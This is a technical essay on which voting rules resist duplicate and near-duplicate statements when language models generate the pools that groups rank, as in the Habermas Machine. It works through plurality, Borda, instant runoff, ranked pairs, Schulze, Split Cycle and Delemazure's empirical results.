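The researchers also tried the procedure on text. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write descriptions of Paris and play annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. They then fitted scores to two sets of comparisons, one of which contained additional near-duplicates. Descriptions about romance had the highest average score without the duplicates, but descriptions about art had the highest with them. A version of the fit that gives less weight to similar texts kept the averages roughly stable. The test shows that copies don't have to be exact to change which kind of answer scores highest. The researchers added the duplicates deliberately and used a model in place of people, and they say the test doesn't indicate how common the problem is.

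### The rule and the generator together

Whether duplicates help a position depends on the voting rule and on which position the generator repeats. Let the pool contain a copies of S and b copies of V, with at least one of each. Under plurality, if each position's supporters divide evenly over its copies, S wins when

60/a > 40/b.

Under Borda, suppose all voters agree on the best copy of each position. The best copy of S gets 60b points for its wins over the vague texts and 100(a − 1) for its wins over its own copies. The best copy of V gets 40a + 100(b − 1). Subtracting the second total from the first leaves 60a − 40b, so S wins when

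60a > 40b.

Plurality in effect divides a position's support by its number of copies, and Borda multiplies the support by that number. In a pool of 16 texts, S wins under both rules only if it has seven, eight or nine of them. Borda elects V if S has six or fewer copies, and plurality elects V if S has ten or more, as long as V appears in the pool.

The number of copies varies from pool to pool when the generator draws its samples independently. The table gives the chance that V, the minority position, wins in a pool of 16, under the same assumptions about how voters treat the copies.

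| Share of the generator's samples that state S | V wins under plurality | V wins under Borda |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | under 1% | 82% |
| 50% | 23% | 23% |
| 70% | 82% | under 1% |

Even if the generator leaned towards neither position, the minority would win in nearly a quarter of pools under either rule. If the generator leans one way, the error becomes systematic. Plurality hurts the position that the model writes most readily, while Borda helps it.

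Real voters would fall between the two assumptions, and with more than two positions, crowding would add to the uncertainty. But a designer who replaced plurality with Borda to stop vote splitting would often reverse the error. To choose between them on these grounds, the designer would have to know which position the generator would over-produce and how closely voters would agree about its paraphrases. If the copies are exact clones, the designer can avoid this choice by using a rule such as instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs or Schulze.

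## Which voting rules are clone-proof, and why?

Instant-runoff voting, ranked pairs and Schulze all elect the majority position in the 60/40 electorate, whichever position the generator repeats and however the voters order the copies. When instant runoff eliminates a clone, its votes pass to another clone. Ranked pairs and Schulze use head-to-head margins, and every clone has the same margin against any given non-clone.

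### Instant-runoff voting

Each voter ranks the pool, and the count repeats two steps until one statement is left:

1. Count the ballots on which each remaining statement comes first.
2. Remove the statement with the fewest first places from every ballot.

When the count removes a clone while another member of its clone set is still in the pool, each ballot that ranked the removed clone first among the remaining statements goes to another clone in the set. This happens because no voter ranks an outsider between clones, so no outsider's total changes.

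Clones also don't change the order in which outsiders are removed. Consider a shorter count in which a single text replaces the clone set and receives all its first places. If the full count removes an outsider, that outsider has fewer first places than any remaining clone, and so fewer than the clones combined, which means the shorter count would remove it next too. If the full count removes the last remaining clone, that clone holds all the set's first places, so the shorter count would remove the single text too. The outsiders therefore leave in the same order in both counts, and the clones' position wins in one if and only if it wins in the other.

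In the pool of S1, S2 and V, the first-place counts are 30, 30 and 40. S1 and S2 tie for last, and whichever is eliminated, the other receives its votes and beats V by 60 to 40. In the pool of S, V1 and V2, S starts with 60 of the 100 first places, so later transfers can't change the result.

### Ranked pairs

Tideman designed ranked pairs specifically to be independent of clones. It also elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, which instant runoff does not always do. The procedure is as follows:

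1. List every pair in which one statement beats the other, from the largest margin to the smallest.
2. Go down the list and lock in an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser, but skip any arrow that would complete a cycle with the arrows already locked.
3. Elect the statement that no arrow points to.

A profile from Conitzer and colleagues, with 23 voters and three statements (here called P, Q and R), shows why step 2 is necessary. R beats P by a margin of 7, Q beats R by 3, and P beats Q by 1. The rule locks R → P and then Q → R. It skips P → Q, which would complete a cycle, and elects Q. Instant runoff elects P from the same ballots, so two clone-proof rules can produce different winners even when the pool contains no duplicates. Borda elects R.

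We can see why clones can't change the result by first assuming that the only equal margins are those between the clones and the same outsider. If an outsider z beats the clones, an arrow from z to a clone c would complete a cycle only if locked arrows already led from c back to z. On any such route, the last arrow out of the clone set goes from some clone c′ to an outsider x. Every clone beats x by the same margin, so the rule considered all their arrows to x at the same stage and, by the same reasoning, locked them all. A route back to z therefore exists from every clone or from none, so the rule locks all the arrows from z to the clones or skips them all. The same holds for arrows from the clones to an outsider.

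Arrows between two clones don't affect outsiders either. If a route enters the set at one clone and leaves at another, another route enters and leaves at the same clone. So the arrows outside the set are the same as if the position had a single text.

Suppose all 100 voters prefer V1 to V2 in the pool of S, V1 and V2. The rule locks V1 → V2 first, with a margin of 100, and then S → V1 and S → V2, with margins of 20. No arrow points to S, so S wins. In the pool of S1, S2 and V, both versions of S have arrows to V, so one of them wins.

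### Schulze

The Schulze rule takes account of indirect victories. A path from x to y is a chain of different statements that begins with x and ends with y, and its strength is the smallest margin between neighbours in the chain. Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, defines the rule in terms of the strongest path in each direction:

1. Work out the margin for every pair of statements.
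2. For every x and y, find P(x, y), the strength of the strongest path from x to y.
3. Elect a statement x for which P(x, y) ≥ P(y, x) for every other statement y.

At least one statement always passes this test, and several may tie. Schulze also allows other measures of a link's strength, such as the number of voters on the winning side, but they all give the same order when every ballot ranks every statement without ties. In the 23-voter profile, the strongest path from Q to P goes through R, with margins of 3 and 7, so its strength is 3. The strongest path from P to Q is the direct one, with a strength of 1. Q also beats R, so it wins, as it does under ranked pairs.

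Clones can't create new, stronger paths, because any path that passes through several clones has a shorter version that is at least as strong. Consider a path from z to w through two clones, z → A1 → A2 → w, with margins of 21, 5 and 13. Its strength is 5. Since A1 and A2 are clones, z also beats A2 by 21, so the path z → A2 → w has margins of 21 and 13 and a strength of 13.

Schulze's proof applies this idea to the three kinds of path that involve clones:

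- **From an outsider to a clone g.** Cut the path at the first clone it reaches and replace that clone with g. The last remaining link keeps its margin.
- **From a clone g to an outsider.** Start the path at the last clone it contains and replace that clone with g. The first remaining link keeps its margin.
- **From one outsider to another.** Find the first and the last clone on the path, remove everything between them, and use a single clone in their place.

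Each change removes links and leaves the remaining margins unchanged, so the smallest margin can't fall. Conversely, any path that exists when the position has one text also exists when it has several, with any clone in that text's place. The strongest paths between outsiders, and between an outsider and the position, are therefore equally strong in both pools.

An outsider therefore wins in one pool if and only if it wins in the other. If the position won with one text, no outsider beats any of its clones in the larger pool. A clone might still lose to another clone, but the relation "has the stronger path" never forms a cycle, so at least one clone is unbeaten and wins.

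With the 60/40 electorate, the majority position wins in both pools. In the pool of S, V1 and V2, S has a path of strength 20 to each vague text, while every path to S ends with a link of −20. In the pool of S1, S2 and V, every path from V begins with a link of −20.

### Why electing Condorcet winners is not enough

Ranked pairs and Schulze both elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, but this alone doesn't make a rule clone-proof. The minimax rule does the same, yet it isn't clone-proof. It elects the statement whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, so it always elects a Condorcet winner, which has no defeats.

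Suppose 99 voters choose between statements A and B, and A wins 55 to 44. Now suppose a language model replaces A with three paraphrases, A1, A2 and A3. The same 55 voters rank all three above B, and the other 44 rank all three below it. Among the paraphrases, a third of the voters prefer the order A1, A2, A3, another third prefer A2, A3, A1, and the rest prefer A3, A1, A2.

Each paraphrase beats B by 11 votes. But A1 beats A2, A2 beats A3, and A3 beats A1, each by 66 to 33, so each paraphrase loses once by 33 votes. B's worst defeat is by 11 votes, so minimax elects B even though it loses to every other statement in the pool.

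Under Schulze, every paraphrase has a path of strength 11 to B, and every path from B begins with a link of −11, so B can't win. The three paraphrases have paths of strength 33 to one another, so they tie, and choosing among them only affects the wording.

Minimax fails here because it treats a defeat by a paraphrase the same as a defeat by a rival position. Schulze describes his rule as a slight modification of minimax and shows that the rule's winner always comes from a clone-proof version of the minimax choice. That version compares groups of statements by the strongest link into each group from outside. This link is −11 (from B) for the group of three paraphrases and 11 for B alone, so the paraphrases are preferable.

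He also cites simulations by Wright in which the two rules agreed in almost 99 per cent of random elections. This is weaker evidence that they would agree on a machine-written pool, where paraphrases may be much more common than similar candidates are in random elections.

Small groups need more paraphrases to produce the same failure. Suppose a group of five prefers A to B by three to two. B loses by a margin of 1, so the failure requires every paraphrase of A to lose to another paraphrase by a larger margin, which means at least four to one. Some of the paraphrases must then form a cycle of such majorities. Each link in the cycle needs at least four voters who agree with it, so a cycle of length L needs at least 4L agreements. No voter can agree with every link, so five voters supply at most 5(L − 1), and L must be at least 5. Five paraphrases of one position would be unsurprising in a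 pool of 16, but voters would also have to rank them in an unusually regular way.

### Copeland, Kemeny and Split Cycle

Two other rules that always elect a Condorcet winner also fail clone independence. Copeland's rule elects the statement with the most head-to-head wins. Kemeny's rule chooses the ordering of the pool that contradicts the fewest pairwise preferences on the ballots and elects the statement at the top.

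A single profile shows both failures. Of 13 voters, four rank x above y above z, four rank y above z above x, and five rank z above x above y. So x beats y by 5 votes, y beats z by 3, and z beats x by 5.

Under Copeland, each statement has one win, and all three tie. Adding a second copy of y gives x another win. The preferred copy of y also has two wins, because it beats both z and the other copy. Copying y therefore removes z from the tie, since z still has only one win.

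Kemeny has to override at least one of the three majorities, and it picks the order that overrides the smallest total margin. With one copy of y, it overrides the margin of 3 for y over z, which gives the order z, x, y. With two copies of y, keeping z first would override two margins of 3, a total of 6, whereas reversing z's victory over x overrides a margin of only 5. The best order now starts with x and ends with z, which is another case of crowding. Ranked pairs and Schulze elect z in both pools.

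Split Cycle, a newer rule from Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, is clone-proof. It has two steps:

1. In every majority cycle, mark the win or wins with the smallest margin.
2. After checking all the cycles, discard the marked wins. A statement wins if none of the remaining wins is against it.

Holliday and Pacuit show that under Split Cycle, a win of x over y is kept exactly when its margin is larger than the strength of every path from y back to x. Adding clones doesn't change the margins between outsiders or the strength of the strongest paths between them, so the argument for Schulze largely carries over. In the example with 99 voters, Split Cycle discards the three wins between paraphrases and keeps the three wins over B.

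Every Schulze winner and every ranked pairs winner is also a Split Cycle winner, so Split Cycle leaves more ties. But it also limits the effect of adding statements that aren't clones. If statement x is a winner before a new statement is added, and a majority prefers x to the new statement, then x remains a winner. Schulze and ranked pairs don't guarantee this. The guarantee matters for generated pools because a generator adds new positions as well as repeats.

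### Approval votes and ratings

Under approval voting, each voter approves any number of statements, and the one with the most approvals wins. Under absolute ratings, each voter scores every statement, and the one with the highest average wins. Conitzer and colleagues mention both as possible formats for human feedback to AI systems.

Exact duplicates don't affect approval voting or score voting if voters judge each statement by itself. If 60 voters approve S and 40 approve V, a second copy of V also gets 40 approvals, and S still has 60. Votes don't split because a voter can approve both copies, and teaming doesn't occur because a copy adds nothing to the original's score. A duplicate here is a statement that every voter approves or rates exactly like the original. Statements that are adjacent in every ranking don't necessarily qualify, because a voter's threshold could fall between them.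 Delemazure notes that the clone axiom also has a version for approval preferences.

The protection disappears if voters adjust their approval threshold to the pool. Suppose statements S, V and B have the following values for 100 voters, and each voter approves every statement they value above the pool's average.

| Statement | Value for 60 voters | Value for 40 voters |
|---|---|---|
| S | 10 | 0 |
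| V | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 |

With one copy of each statement, the average is 5.3 for every voter. Everyone approves V, which wins with 100 approvals to 60 for S and 40 for B. If the generator writes S twice, the average rises to 6.5 for the 60 voters, who stop approving V. It falls to 4 for the other 40, who approve the same statements as before. The two copies of S now tie for first with 60 approvals each, and V has 40. The extra copy has changed the winner from a compromise to the majority's favourite, although no voter's opinion of any statement has changed.

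Such thresholds are probably common. People looking at a list may well approve the better statements on it, and people rating texts may use the whole scale, however narrow the range of the pool. A system could reduce the effect by showing statements one at a time or by giving voters a fixed standard, such as whether they would sign the statement.

Duplicates also cause a problem when each voter sees only some of the statements. If 100 voters each rate three statements chosen at random from a pool of ten, each statement gets about 30 ratings. If 60 per cent of people support a statement, the estimate of its support has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If duplicates increase the pool to 20 statements, each gets about 15 ratings and the standard error rises to almost 13 points. The position with the most copies also has the most chances for one of them to score well by luck, so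 choosing the statement with the highest average favours that position.

If the system didn't show every statement equally often, total approvals would be a worse measure than average approval per viewing. If the copies of a position shared a fixed number of viewings, they would split its approvals, much as clones split first-place votes under plurality.

A reward model that scores one statement for one member at a time comes close to judging each statement by itself. Averaging its scores across members would prevent exact copies from affecting the result. But averaging requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which was one reason the Habermas Machine's builders chose rankings.

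### Choosing between the clone-proof rules

The table gives the verdict for each rule when the copies are exact clones.

| Rule | Independent of clones? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | Copies divide the first places of their position. |
| Borda | No | Every copy ranked below a statement adds to its score. |
| Minimax | No | A defeat by another paraphrase counts like a defeat by a rival. |
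| Copeland | No | Each copy counts as a separate win or loss for the others. |
| Kemeny | No | Copies multiply the weight of some majorities and not of others. |
| Instant runoff | Yes | Votes pass from a removed clone to another clone. |
| Ranked pairs | Yes, with suitable tie-breaking | The rule treats the arrows to and from all clones alike. |
| Schulze | Yes | Every path through several clones has a shorter one that is at least as strong. |
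| Split Cycle | Yes | Clones don't change which wins between outsiders survive. |
| Approval and ratings | Only if voters judge each statement by itself | A copy then leaves all other totals unchanged. |

Instant runoff is the easiest of these rules to explain, but it can reject a widely acceptable statement because few people rank it first. Holliday and Pacuit give a simplified version of the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, with 100 voters. In their example, 37 voters rank the Republican first, the Democrat second and the Progressive third, 29 rank the Democrat first, the Progressive second and the Republican third, and 34 rank the Progressive first, the Democrat second and the Republican third.

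The Democrat beats the Progressive by 66 to 34 and the Republican by 63 to 37, but has only 29 first-place votes and is eliminated first. The Progressive then wins. Without the Republican, the Democrat would have won. The Republican isn't a clone of anyone, so this result is compatible with independence of clones. Eliminating the Condorcet winner for lack of first-place votes is a serious drawback in a system meant to find common ground.

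Ranked pairs and Schulze avoid that failure, but their counts are more complicated. *Obvious Independence of Clones* considers whether an observer with very limited computing power could follow the count and see that clones make no difference. By its definition, instant runoff and ranked pairs pass this test and Schulze fails. This may matter when a group has to accept a result that someone reads out to them, but it matters less in a simulated election over 16 samples, because no member watches the count.

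### Ties

Ties between winning margins are a minor problem in a large election, but they are very common in a five-person group. If nobody gives two statements the same rank, the majority in each pair has three, four or five voters, so the winning margin can only be 1, 3 or 5. Four finalists form six pairs, so at least two of the margins must be equal.

Cycles make the problem worse. Each ballot agrees with at most two of the three majorities in a three-statement cycle, so five ballots give at most ten agreements. Each majority needs at least three, so the majorities must be 3, 3 and 3 (margins of 1, 1 and 1) or 4, 3 and 3 (margins of 3, 1 and 1). At least two majorities therefore tie for the smallest margin, and in a pool of three, neither ranked pairs nor Schulze can settle the cycle without a tie-breaker. If five people ranked three statements at random, such a cycle would occur about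 7 per cent of the time.

Equal margins can also make ranked pairs violate independence of clones. Holliday and Pacuit point out that Tideman's original result covers only profiles without ties, apart from equal margins that clones make unavoidable. Zavist and Tideman showed in 1989 that the original rule, which selects every candidate that wins under some order of the tied pairs, is not clone-proof in general.

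Ties can make ranked pairs separate clones, as a five-voter example from Schulze helps to show. Two voters rank x above y above z, two rank y above z above x, and one ranks z above x above y. The margins are 3 for y over z, 1 for x over y and 1 for z over x. Suppose x has two copies, x1 and x2. Ranked pairs locks y → z first. The arrows x1 → y and z → x2 both have a margin of 1, so an arbitrary order of the tied pairs could put them next, and the rule would lock both. The final order would then be x1, y, z, x2, which separates the clones. The earlier argument fails here because it depended on the rule treating all the arrows to and from the clones alike. Separating the clones doesn't change the winning position in this example, but the result of Zavist and Tideman means that ties can change it in other profiles.

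Their solution orders the tied pairs by one designated voter's ballot. If that voter ranks a above b above c, the rule processes the pair of a and b first, then a and c, then b and c. The designated voter also ranks clones next to one another, so the rule handles their tied arrows in the same way and the clones stay together.

The drawback is that one person's ballot has more influence than the others. As Holliday and Pacuit report, Tideman later suggested counting a statement as a winner if it wins with at least one voter in the designated role. This treats all voters equally and preserves independence of clones, but it can leave several winners. Alternatively, choosing the designated voter at random would give everyone an equal chance of having the extra influence, and a position's chance of winning would not depend on how many copies it has.

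Schulze's basic rule returns all the tied winners, and independence of clones holds for that set. It can fail when the system has to choose one winner from the set. In the five-voter example, x and y tie. If x is replaced by two copies, x1 and x2, and three of the five voters prefer x1 to x2, then x1, x2 and y all tie. Drawing one of the tied texts at random would raise position x's chance of winning from one half to two thirds. Choosing the text that the generator wrote first would also favor the position with more copies, because that position is more likely to include the earliest text.

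Schulze proposes drawing ballots instead of texts. The first ballot drawn decides which of the tied links counts as stronger, unless it supports both or neither, in which case another ballot is drawn. A ballot with x or y first makes that text win, while the ballot with z first leads to drawing again. Each position therefore has an even chance, and copies of x don't change it. A designer who chooses a clone-proof rule for small groups should choose the tie-breaker just as carefully.

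### Which clone wins

A clone-proof rule can still elect the less popular of two clones. Berker and colleagues give an example with 12 voters, two clones and two other candidates.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A1 | A2 | B | C |
| 2 | A2 | A1 | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A2 | A1 |
| 3 | C | A2 | A1 | B |

Instant runoff removes A2 first, because only two voters rank it first. It then removes C, and A1 beats B eight votes to four. Position A wins, as it would if it had only one text. But nine of the 12 voters prefer A2 to A1. If these were two wordings of a group statement, the group would issue the one that three quarters of its members liked less. The same happens in the Burlington example, where the Democrat and the Progressive are exact clones and instant runoff elects the one that 66 of 100 voters rank below the other.

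Composition consistency rules out such results. It requires the outcome of the full vote to match the outcome of a vote in two stages:

1. Treat each clone set as a single candidate and use the rule to choose the winning set.
2. Use the same rule on the members of that set alone.

In the table, position A wins the first stage and A2 wins the second, by nine votes to three. Berker and colleagues prove that every composition-consistent rule is independent of clones. The converse is false, since instant runoff, Schulze and Split Cycle are independent of clones but not composition-consistent.

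Schulze's failure is milder than instant runoff's in the researchers' counterexample. Fifteen voters rank four candidates, two of whom, b and c, are clones. Eight voters prefer b to c and seven prefer c to b, so b wins the second stage. In the full vote, the clones as a group form a cycle with the two outsiders, and paths of strength 3 connect b to c and c to b. These paths outweigh b's direct margin of 1, so the outsiders cause the clones to tie despite the voters' small but clear preference for b.

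Schulze's claim that his method is composition-consistent applies to the more detailed version, which settles ties by drawing ballots. Berker and colleagues study the basic rule, which returns every tied winner, so his claim doesn't contradict this result. A system described as using Schulze's method may use either version, or add a tie-breaker that has neither guarantee.

Ranked pairs with a designated voter is composition-consistent. The version that elects every alternative that wins under at least one choice of designated voter is independent of clones but not composition-consistent. Berker and colleagues prove this with an example in which one voter ranks a above b above c and the other ranks c above b above a. The rule elects a and c from the full pool. If a and b are treated as one set, that set ties with c in the first stage and a ties with b in the second, so the two-stage vote elects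 all three. Among the variants of ranked pairs they examine, composition consistency therefore requires treating voters unequally.

They also offer a way to avoid this choice, a procedure that turns any rule that treats the candidates equally into a composition-consistent one. The procedure arranges the clone sets in a tree, since one set may contain another. Starting at the top, it treats each main branch as a candidate and uses the original rule to pick one, then continues within that branch until it reaches a single text. Even plurality becomes clone-proof. In the 12-voter example, plurality with this procedure would give position A five votes, B four and C three, and then choose A2 over A1.

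The converted rule still elects a Condorcet winner if the original did, and still treats voters equally. It may lose monotonicity, the property that ranking a winner higher never makes it lose, because changing one ballot can break up a clone set and alter the tree.

The calculation is small enough for any deliberation system. For n voters and m statements, building the tree takes a number of steps roughly proportional to n × m³, which is about 20,000 for five voters and 16 statements. It would be simpler to let voters vote again on the paraphrases of the winning position, but someone would have to decide which texts are paraphrases. The rankings can be used to decide this only if every voter ranked those texts consecutively.

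## Does clone-proofness survive when statements are only nearly identical?

Clone-proofness survives only in part. Delemazure found that no rule that follows the majority between two statements can treat every pair of near-clones as interchangeable, even if only one voter in a thousand ranks another statement between them. But Delemazure also found that two clone-proof rules handled near-clones better than plurality and Borda did in the Habermas Machine's data.

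### Measuring the distance from exact clones

Delemazure uses two measures of how far statements x and y are from being clones:

- **α** is the share of voters who place at least one other statement between x and y. If those voters left, x and y would be exact clones.
- **β** is the average number of statements that voters place between x and y. This is also the average number of swaps of neighbouring statements that each ballot needs before x and y stand together.

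α and β are both zero for exact clones, but they can order other pairs differently by closeness. Suppose five people rank 16 statements. Four of them put two paraphrases next to each other, and the fifth puts one first and the other last, with 14 statements between them. Then α is 1/5 = 0.2 and β is 14/5 = 2.8. Another pair is adjacent in three of the rankings and separated by one statement in the other two, so α and β are both 2/5 = 0.4. The first pair is therefore closer by α but farther apart by β.

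In any profile with m statements, the average over all pairs is (m − 2)/m for α and (m − 2)/3 for β. In a pool of four statements, α averages 0.5 and β averages 0.67. In a pool of 16, the averages are 0.875 and 4.67, so an α of 0.2 is much more unusual there. In a group of five voters, an α of 0.2 corresponds to one voter and is the smallest value above zero.

We can calculate how much the separating voters affect the margins. A voter who ranks x above z above y adds 1 to the margin of x over z and subtracts 1 from the margin of y over z. A voter who doesn't put z between x and y changes both margins equally. So

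M(x, z) − M(y, z) = 2 × (voters who rank x above z above y − voters who rank y above z above x).

If a fraction α of n voters separate x and y by ranking a rival between them, the margins of x and y against that rival differ by at most 2αn votes. For exact clones the difference is zero, which makes ranked pairs and Schulze clone-proof. If one voter in a group of five separates x and y, the difference is at most 2. A rival that beats x by four votes to one must therefore also beat y, but a rival that beats x by three to two may lose to y. Near-clones can have different results against the same rival only in close contests, which are common in small groups.

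### Why no majority rule can treat near-clones as clones

The natural extension of clone independence would apply to every pair of statements whose α is below some threshold. It would require that after either statement is removed, the same other statements win as before, and that if one of the pair won before, the remaining one wins now.

Delemazure proves that no rule can meet this requirement for any threshold above zero if it follows the majority when only two statements are left. His proof uses three statements, which could be these:

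- a: "Sixteen-year-olds should have the vote in all elections."
- b: "Sixteen-year-olds should have the vote in local elections only."
- c: "The voting age should stay at 18."

Let k voters rank them a, b, c, and let another k rank them c, b, a. One last voter, who wants full reform or none, ranks them a, c, b. Every voter puts b next to c, so those two are exact clones. Only the last voter separates a from b, so α for that pair is 1/(2k + 1). Then a beats both b and c, and c beats b, all by k + 1 votes to k.

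Whichever statement the rule elects, it breaks the requirement:

- If a wins, remove a. Its near-clone b should now win, but c beats b.
- If b wins, remove b. Its clone c should now win, but a beats c.
- If c wins, remove c. Its clone b should now win, but a beats b.

Increasing k brings α as close to zero as we like, so no threshold is low enough. The example already works for a group of five with k = 2.

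The requirement fails because b is in the middle of almost every ranking, next to both a and c, although a and c are opposites. A rule that treated b as interchangeable with each of them would have to treat a and c as interchangeable too.

Replacing majority rule doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a system elects the statement with the highest average rating, and a rival's average falls between those of two paraphrases. The higher-rated paraphrase wins, but if the generator hadn't written it, the rival would have won.

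### A weaker requirement, and how it fails

Delemazure acknowledges that the full requirement may be too strict. His weaker version requires only that at least one of the two texts can be removed without changing the result. The three-statement example satisfies it, because a still wins after b is removed. The weaker version prevents a position from winning with two texts when it would lose with either one alone, or losing with two when it would win with either one alone.

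With four or more statements, instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze all violate even this version for any α above zero. Delemazure's example for ranked pairs and Schulze has 226 voters when k is 100.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | d | a | b | c |
| 100 | c | a | b | d |
| 10 | b | c | a | d |
| 4 | d | c | a | b |
| 3 | c | a | d | b |
| 2 | a | b | d | c |

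Only 13 voters rank anything between a and b. Ten of them put c there and three put d, so α is about 0.06. The margins are 206 for a over b, 12 for b over c, 8 for c over a, 4 for a over d and 2 for d over b, while c and d are tied.

Ranked pairs locks a → b and then b → c. It skips c → a, which would complete a cycle, and then locks a → d and d → b. No locked arrow points to a, so a wins. Schulze also elects a. The strongest path from a to c has a strength of 12, against 8 in the other direction, and the strongest path from a to d has a strength of 4, against 2.

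If b is removed, a loses to c by 8 votes with no indirect path to offset this, and both rules elect c. If a is removed instead, d beats b, b beats c, and both rules elect d. The position that a and b share wins only when both texts are present, because b beats the statement that defeats a (c), and a beats the statement that defeats b (d).

The same thing can happen under instant runoff. In Delemazure's example, again with k at 100, only four of the 405 voters separate a from b. The first-place counts are 102 each for a and b, 101 for c and 100 for d. d is eliminated first, its votes go to a, and a eventually wins. If either a or b is missing from the pool, two of its supporters vote for d instead of the other near-clone. d is then one vote ahead of c, so c is eliminated first. All of c's votes go to d, which wins by 203 to 202.

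In both examples the contests that matter are very close. Adding voters to the 226-voter profile in the same pattern makes α smaller but leaves the margins at 12, 8, 4 and 2. With about 20,000 voters, margins that small would be very unlikely. The theorem shows that no threshold for α is safe, but it doesn't show that failures are common in large electorates. Five-person groups are different, because three to two is the closest possible majority there and also quite a common one.

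### Conditions under which one text can safely go

The weaker requirement does hold in three kinds of pool:

1. **Three statements.** Ranked pairs and Schulze satisfy it for every α, and instant runoff satisfies it for α up to one third, provided that the rule produces a single winner.
2. **A Condorcet winner.** Every rule that always elects Condorcet winners satisfies it. At most one of the two near-clones is the Condorcet winner, and removing the other doesn't affect any of the winner's victories.
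3. **A top cycle of three.** Suppose there is no Condorcet winner, but three statements beat everything else in the pool and form a cycle among themselves. Ranked pairs and Schulze then satisfy the requirement if no majorities are tied.

The one-third limit for instant runoff follows from counting voters in a pool of two near-clones, a and b, and an outsider c. If a or b has the fewest first places, instant runoff eliminates it first, so removing it beforehand changes nothing. If c has the fewest, at most a third of voters rank it first. Within the limit, at most another third rank it between a and b, and the rest rank it last. At least half of the voters who separate a and b must rank the same one of them above c, as does everyone who ranks c last. Together they make up at least half of all voters, so c cannot beat that near-clone if the other is removed.

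For the third result, suppose x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, where x and y are the near-clones. If z won the full vote, removing y is safe because z beats x. If x or y won, removing x is safe because y beats z.

This result requires a single winner, though Delemazure states it without that condition. If three voters rank the statements x > y > z, y > z > x, and z > x > y, all three statements tie. When x and y are the near-duplicates, removing x lets y beat z, so z no longer wins. Removing y instead lets z beat x, so the position that x and y share no longer wins. A five-person group with a top cycle of three always has this problem under the basic Schulze rule, because at least two majorities in the cycle tie for the smallest margin. A tie-breaker that picks one winner restores the guarantee for pairs inside the cycle.

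Large public elections nearly always meet one of these conditions. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) looked for Condorcet winners in four collections of votes.

| Votes | Number | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 100% |
| Polls on a free online voting service | 22,309 | 73.6% |

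A harder test leaves out elections in which a candidate has a majority of first-place votes. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) includes 182 American elections without such a majority, and 181 of them had a Condorcet winner. The exception, a Minneapolis city council race, had a top cycle of three candidates. Delemazure cites further evidence that when an election with many voters has no Condorcet winner, the top cycle usually has three members.

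Smaller votes have a Condorcet winner less often. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* cites a study by Andrew Myers, who runs the online service in the table. Among the study's non-political polls, 83 per cent of those with at least ten votes had a Condorcet winner, compared with 98.8 per cent of those with at least 300. The subject of the vote may also matter. In the mixed collection of *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86 per cent of all elections had a Condorcet winner, but only 37 per cent of the city rankings did. A further 28 per cent had a city that tied with at least one other and lost to none.

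Deliberation groups are closer in size to the small polls, although an odd number of complete rankings can't produce a tied majority. If five people ranked four statements at random, about 86 per cent of groups would have a Condorcet winner. The share would be lower with 16 statements. Real groups probably have a Condorcet winner more often than random ones, because their members often agree.

Even when a Condorcet winner exists, the guarantee applies if the generator omits the loser of the two paraphrases, but not if it omits the winner. Nobody chooses which one the generator omits, so the stricter requirement is still worth measuring.

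### How the rules did on the Habermas Machine's rankings

Delemazure tested four rules on the five-person rankings in which he had counted exact clones. He removed each text of a pair in turn and checked whether the result held. Besides the exact clones, the data contained 2,751 pairs that one of the five voters separated (α = 0.2).

| Rule | Exact clones: both removals safe | One voter apart: both removals safe | One voter apart: at least one safe | All pairs: both removals safe | Groups in which removing a loser never matters |
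|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 100% | 85% | 96% | 62% | 90% |
| Ranked pairs | 100% | 83% | 96% | 62% | 95% |
| Plurality | 91% | 73% | 92% | 48% | 74% |
| Borda | 91% | 71% | 93% | 54% | 78% |

These figures must be the rates at which the rules satisfy the requirements, although the caption of Delemazure's table says "break". This is because instant runoff and ranked pairs score 100 per cent on exact clones, and Delemazure writes that these two rules satisfy the requirements more often than the others.

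One dissenting voter lowers the success rate by 15 to 20 percentage points under every rule. If a generator had left out one text of such a pair at random, the result would have changed about 10 per cent of the time under the clone-proof rules, instant runoff and ranked pairs, and about 18 per cent of the time under plurality or Borda. The clone-proof rules therefore avoid almost half of the changes.

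Some of those changes aren't errors. When a group has a Condorcet winner, only removing that winner can change the ranked pairs result, and it does so if the winner's near-clone would have lost to a rival. The near-clone did no damage in such a group, since the winner would have won without it. The group preferred one wording to the rival and the rival to the other wording. Changes of this kind probably account for much of the 17 per cent failure rate under ranked pairs.

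The last column better indicates the harm a losing duplicate can do. Under ranked pairs, removing some losing statement would change the result in only 5 per cent of groups, compared with 26 per cent under plurality and 22 per cent under Borda. Since a Condorcet winner prevents such changes under ranked pairs, at most about 95 per cent of these groups had one. The 4 per cent of near-clone pairs for which neither removal was safe under ranked pairs must come from groups without a Condorcet winner, specifically those with tied winners or a cycle through all four statements.

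These rates depend on how Delemazure counted ties. He let each rule return several winners and treated any change in the set of winning outsiders as a failure. Ties are common with five voters, so a system with a fixed tie-breaker could have somewhat different rates.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage is due to clone-proofness. Instant runoff and ranked pairs lead the other two rules by 9 points on exact clones, by 10 to 14 points on pairs one voter apart, and by 8 to 14 points on all pairs. The lead is about as large for pairs that are not even close to being clones, which suggests that these rules are less sensitive to the removal of statements in general. A comparison with minimax would help separate the two explanations. Minimax isn't clone-proof, but it agrees with ranked pairs whenever there is a Condorcet winner, so it would probably have scored almost as well on these small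 pools.

Delemazure left out Schulze, the rule that the Habermas Machine uses, and expects it to behave much like ranked pairs. That guess is reasonable, because the two rules agree whenever there is a Condorcet winner, and Todd and Volić found that they also agreed in all 14 untied public elections without one. It remains uncertain how well they agree when there are ties, which are rare in such elections but common in groups of five.

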